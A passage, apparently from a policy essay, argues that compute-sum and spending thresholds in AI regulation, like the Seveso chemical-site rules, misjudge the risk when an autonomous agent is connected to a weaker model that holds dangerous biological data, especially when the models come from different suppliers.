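Such a boundary would be much less stable than the edge of a chemical site, since a programmer could connect two models in an afternoon and disconnect them the next day. The sum would also be a poor guide to what the combined models could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly autonomous agent and a much weaker model, where only the weaker model has dangerous non-public data about biological threats. The weaker model might add almost nothing to the compute total, yet together the two could pose a serious risk. Seveso's sums are a similarly poor guide to the danger when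 chlorine is next to a flammable liquid.

If one company controls all the models, a duty to examine how they interact would deal with this case better than a sum. But control may be divided, as it was between the two neighbouring firms in Rouen. A business that connects models from three suppliers has trained none of them and may spend little on research, so neither a total of its own training compute nor a $1 billion spending threshold would cover it.
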